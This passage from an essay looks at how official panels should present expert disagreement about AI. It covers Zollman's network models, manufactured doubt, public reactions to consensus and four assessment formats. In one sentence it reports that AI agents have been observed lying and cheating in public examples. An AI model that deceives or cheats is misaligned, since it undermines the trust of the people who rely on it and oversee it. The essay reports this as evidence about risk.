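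If a doctor gives the new treatment to ten patients, there is about a 26% chance that, by bad luck, it will work for four or fewer and so look worse than the old one. If every doctor hears about a few results like this, they may all go back to the old treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two others, some won't learn of the bad results for a while. They keep using the new treatment, and its better results eventually spread. In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but more often settled on the better treatment.

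In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman illustrated this with the history of stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that the idea was largely right. Zollman also found that stubborn researchers can protect a group in the same way as limited communication, but that a group with both may stay divided for far too long.

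Later tests suggest that the effect is real but limited. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, ran the model with many more settings. Having fewer connections helped mainly when the problem was made hard by having few researchers, little data or only a small difference between the options. On easier problems, it slowed the group down and hardly improved its accuracy. In Mason and Watts's experiment, *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), groups of real people searched a virtual landscape for oil, and the better-connected groups did better.

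Zollman's model applies most naturally to questions that researchers can keep testing, such as which methods best measure AI. If an official panel backs one method too early, funders may drop the others. The model applies less naturally to many forecasts about AI, because researchers can't rerun the next ten years.

### When dissent does harm

In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a few scientists, working with industry and political groups, exaggerated the uncertainty about smoking and later about acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change.

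They didn't always have to lie. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner added a propagandist to a model like Zollman's. The propagandist shares only genuine results, but picks the ones that support the wrong conclusion. In the earlier example, 100 honest trials with ten patients each would produce about 26 in which the new treatment looked worse than the old one. A company could publicise those 26 and ignore the rest. If researchers instead put all 1,000 patients into one trial, the chance of a misleading result would be less than 1 in 1,000. Weatherall and his colleagues found that policymakers could end up believing the propagandist even while the scientists agreed on the truth.

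A test for harmful dissent would help, and Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed one in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015). Roughly, dissent does harm when the dissenters break accepted research standards, wrongly rejecting the majority's view would have serious consequences, and the dissenters shift risk from producers to the public. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann replied in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that such tests don't reliably separate bad dissent from good, and that trying to silence dissenters may damage trust.

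The test would be especially hard to use on AI. Tobacco companies wanted people to doubt one thing, that smoking kills, whereas an AI company may want regulators to doubt that its product is dangerous and investors to be certain that it is improving quickly. Researchers also disagree about the standards themselves, such as how much weight to give a forecast that no experiment can test yet. An official panel could still ask dissenters for their evidence and sources of funding, and publish both. This would expose much of the manufactured dissent without requiring the panel to judge anyone's motives.

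### How audiences react to disagreement

Experiments show that people take notice when they are told that experts agree. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing climate change. Participants' estimates of this agreement rose by about 13 percentage points.

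Telling people that scientists agree changes their estimate of that agreement much more than their belief in the science itself. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. Hearing about a consensus once raised people's estimates of agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 71st percentile. It raised their belief in the scientific claim by only 0.12 standard deviations, or to about the 55th percentile.

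Visible disagreement between experts tends to reduce public trust and support. In *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest dissent among scientists made Americans less supportive of environmental policy. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on several kinds of uncertainty in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (2020). They found that disagreement between experts tended to reduce trust or belief, whereas technical uncertainty, such as an error range around a number, usually did no harm and sometimes helped.

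This is a good reason to give a range where a range is enough, but not to hide real disagreement. If experts really are divided, it is sensible for people to become less confident. Most of these experiments concern subjects on which scientists largely agree, so they may not show how people would react to a divided panel on AI. Dissent can sometimes increase acceptance. Michael Salamone's *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (2014) found that a split decision by the US Supreme Court could make opponents of the ruling more willing to accept it, apparently because they took the dissent as a sign that their side had received a fair hearing. This is roughly what Beatty and Moore would predict.

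### Can agreement arrive in time?

Even a well-designed process may be too slow. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court, which excludes some useful evidence because people can't be trusted to use it fairly. Scientists therefore often reach the truth much later than an ideal reasoner would. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about 80 years before scientists broadly agreed and 94 years before the first IPCC report.

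Cotra still defends the court's strict rules. She takes the risk of an AI catastrophe very seriously, but suspects that if governments relied less on established science, the result would more likely be bans on vaccines than good rules for AI. But she also worries that the same caution has "a serious chance of getting us killed" because AI is changing faster than scientists can study it.

Arrhenius is a convenient example because we know he was right. Fisher and Severini describe a less successful forecaster from the same period, the historian Henry Adams. He used the doubling rate of coal production to predict that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1909 a government would have struggled to tell which of the two men to believe, and science's slow rules are meant to deal with that difficulty.

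The official timetables support Cotra's worry. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, ten months after the first. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow more than fivefold in those ten months. The panel can publish shorter briefs between reports, and Bengio's team issued updates between the first two editions of its report, but scientists also need time to agree on shorter documents.

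Cotra is nevertheless fairly hopeful. Researchers used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents or connect them to the internet, and now they can study thousands of public examples of agents lying and cheating. She thinks agreement on the risks could be "dragged along at the speed of AI". This is plausible for claims about how today's systems behave, because new evidence arrives every month, but less so for claims about superintelligence, since much of the decisive evidence might come only after someone has built it.

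Governments can act before scientists agree on everything. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree about the next decade but agree that independent auditors should test the most advanced models. An assessment could therefore report agreement on a measure years before experts agree on the forecasts. Expensive or irreversible measures are harder to agree on, because whether they are worthwhile often depends on which forecast is right.

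### Four ways to write an assessment

An official panel can present its members' views in at least four ways.

| Format | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus text | UN panel's 2026 report | Gives negotiators one starting point | Hides who rejects what, and may omit extremes |
| Majority view with named dissent | 2002 estimate on Iraq | Shows which experts disagree and why | Readers may never see the dissent |
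| Parallel assessments | CIA's Team A and Team B, 1976 | Second team can catch the first team's mistakes | Organisers may pick the second team for its views |
| Agreed facts with rival interpretations | Joint article by the authors of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* | Separates evidence from what people infer from it | Members may disagree about which facts to include |

An official body can name dissenters and still give a clear decision. The Bank of England sets a single interest rate and publishes how each member of its Monetary Policy Committee voted. This is harder for a scientific panel, which has hundreds of findings to report, because a vote on each one would be tedious to read.

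The value of parallel assessments depends on who is chosen for the teams. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside critics, Team B, write a rival to its own estimate of Soviet military power. The organisers chose people who already thought the CIA was too complacent. Team B found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting submarines, but still suggested that it might have deployed one. Much of what the team claimed turned out to be exaggerated. A second team on AI should therefore include people who haven't already made up their minds.

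The fourth format looks the most useful for assessing the pace of AI, because people who disagree about the future often accept the same measurements. A panel could report METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have recently improved 1.9 times as fast as before on one index, along with the range of other estimates. One group of members could explain why they expect the acceleration to spread to real research, and another why they expect the gap between test results and real work to widen. Each group would sign its explanation, give its own probability that agents will complete half of a fixed set of week-long research tasks by the end of 2028, and name a result that would change its mind. Keeping the forecasts separate would avoid averaging two incompatible models into one that nobody believes.

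The panel would need a rule about who may add an interpretation, or the report would fill with eccentric ones. It could require each interpretation to have at least three members' signatures, cited evidence and a forecast that others can check. This rule might exclude a lone dissenter with a good argument, as it might have excluded someone like Arrhenius in 1896, so the panel could publish objections from individuals in an appendix. The summary should include the main rival interpretations next to the findings they concern, since many ministers will read nothing else.
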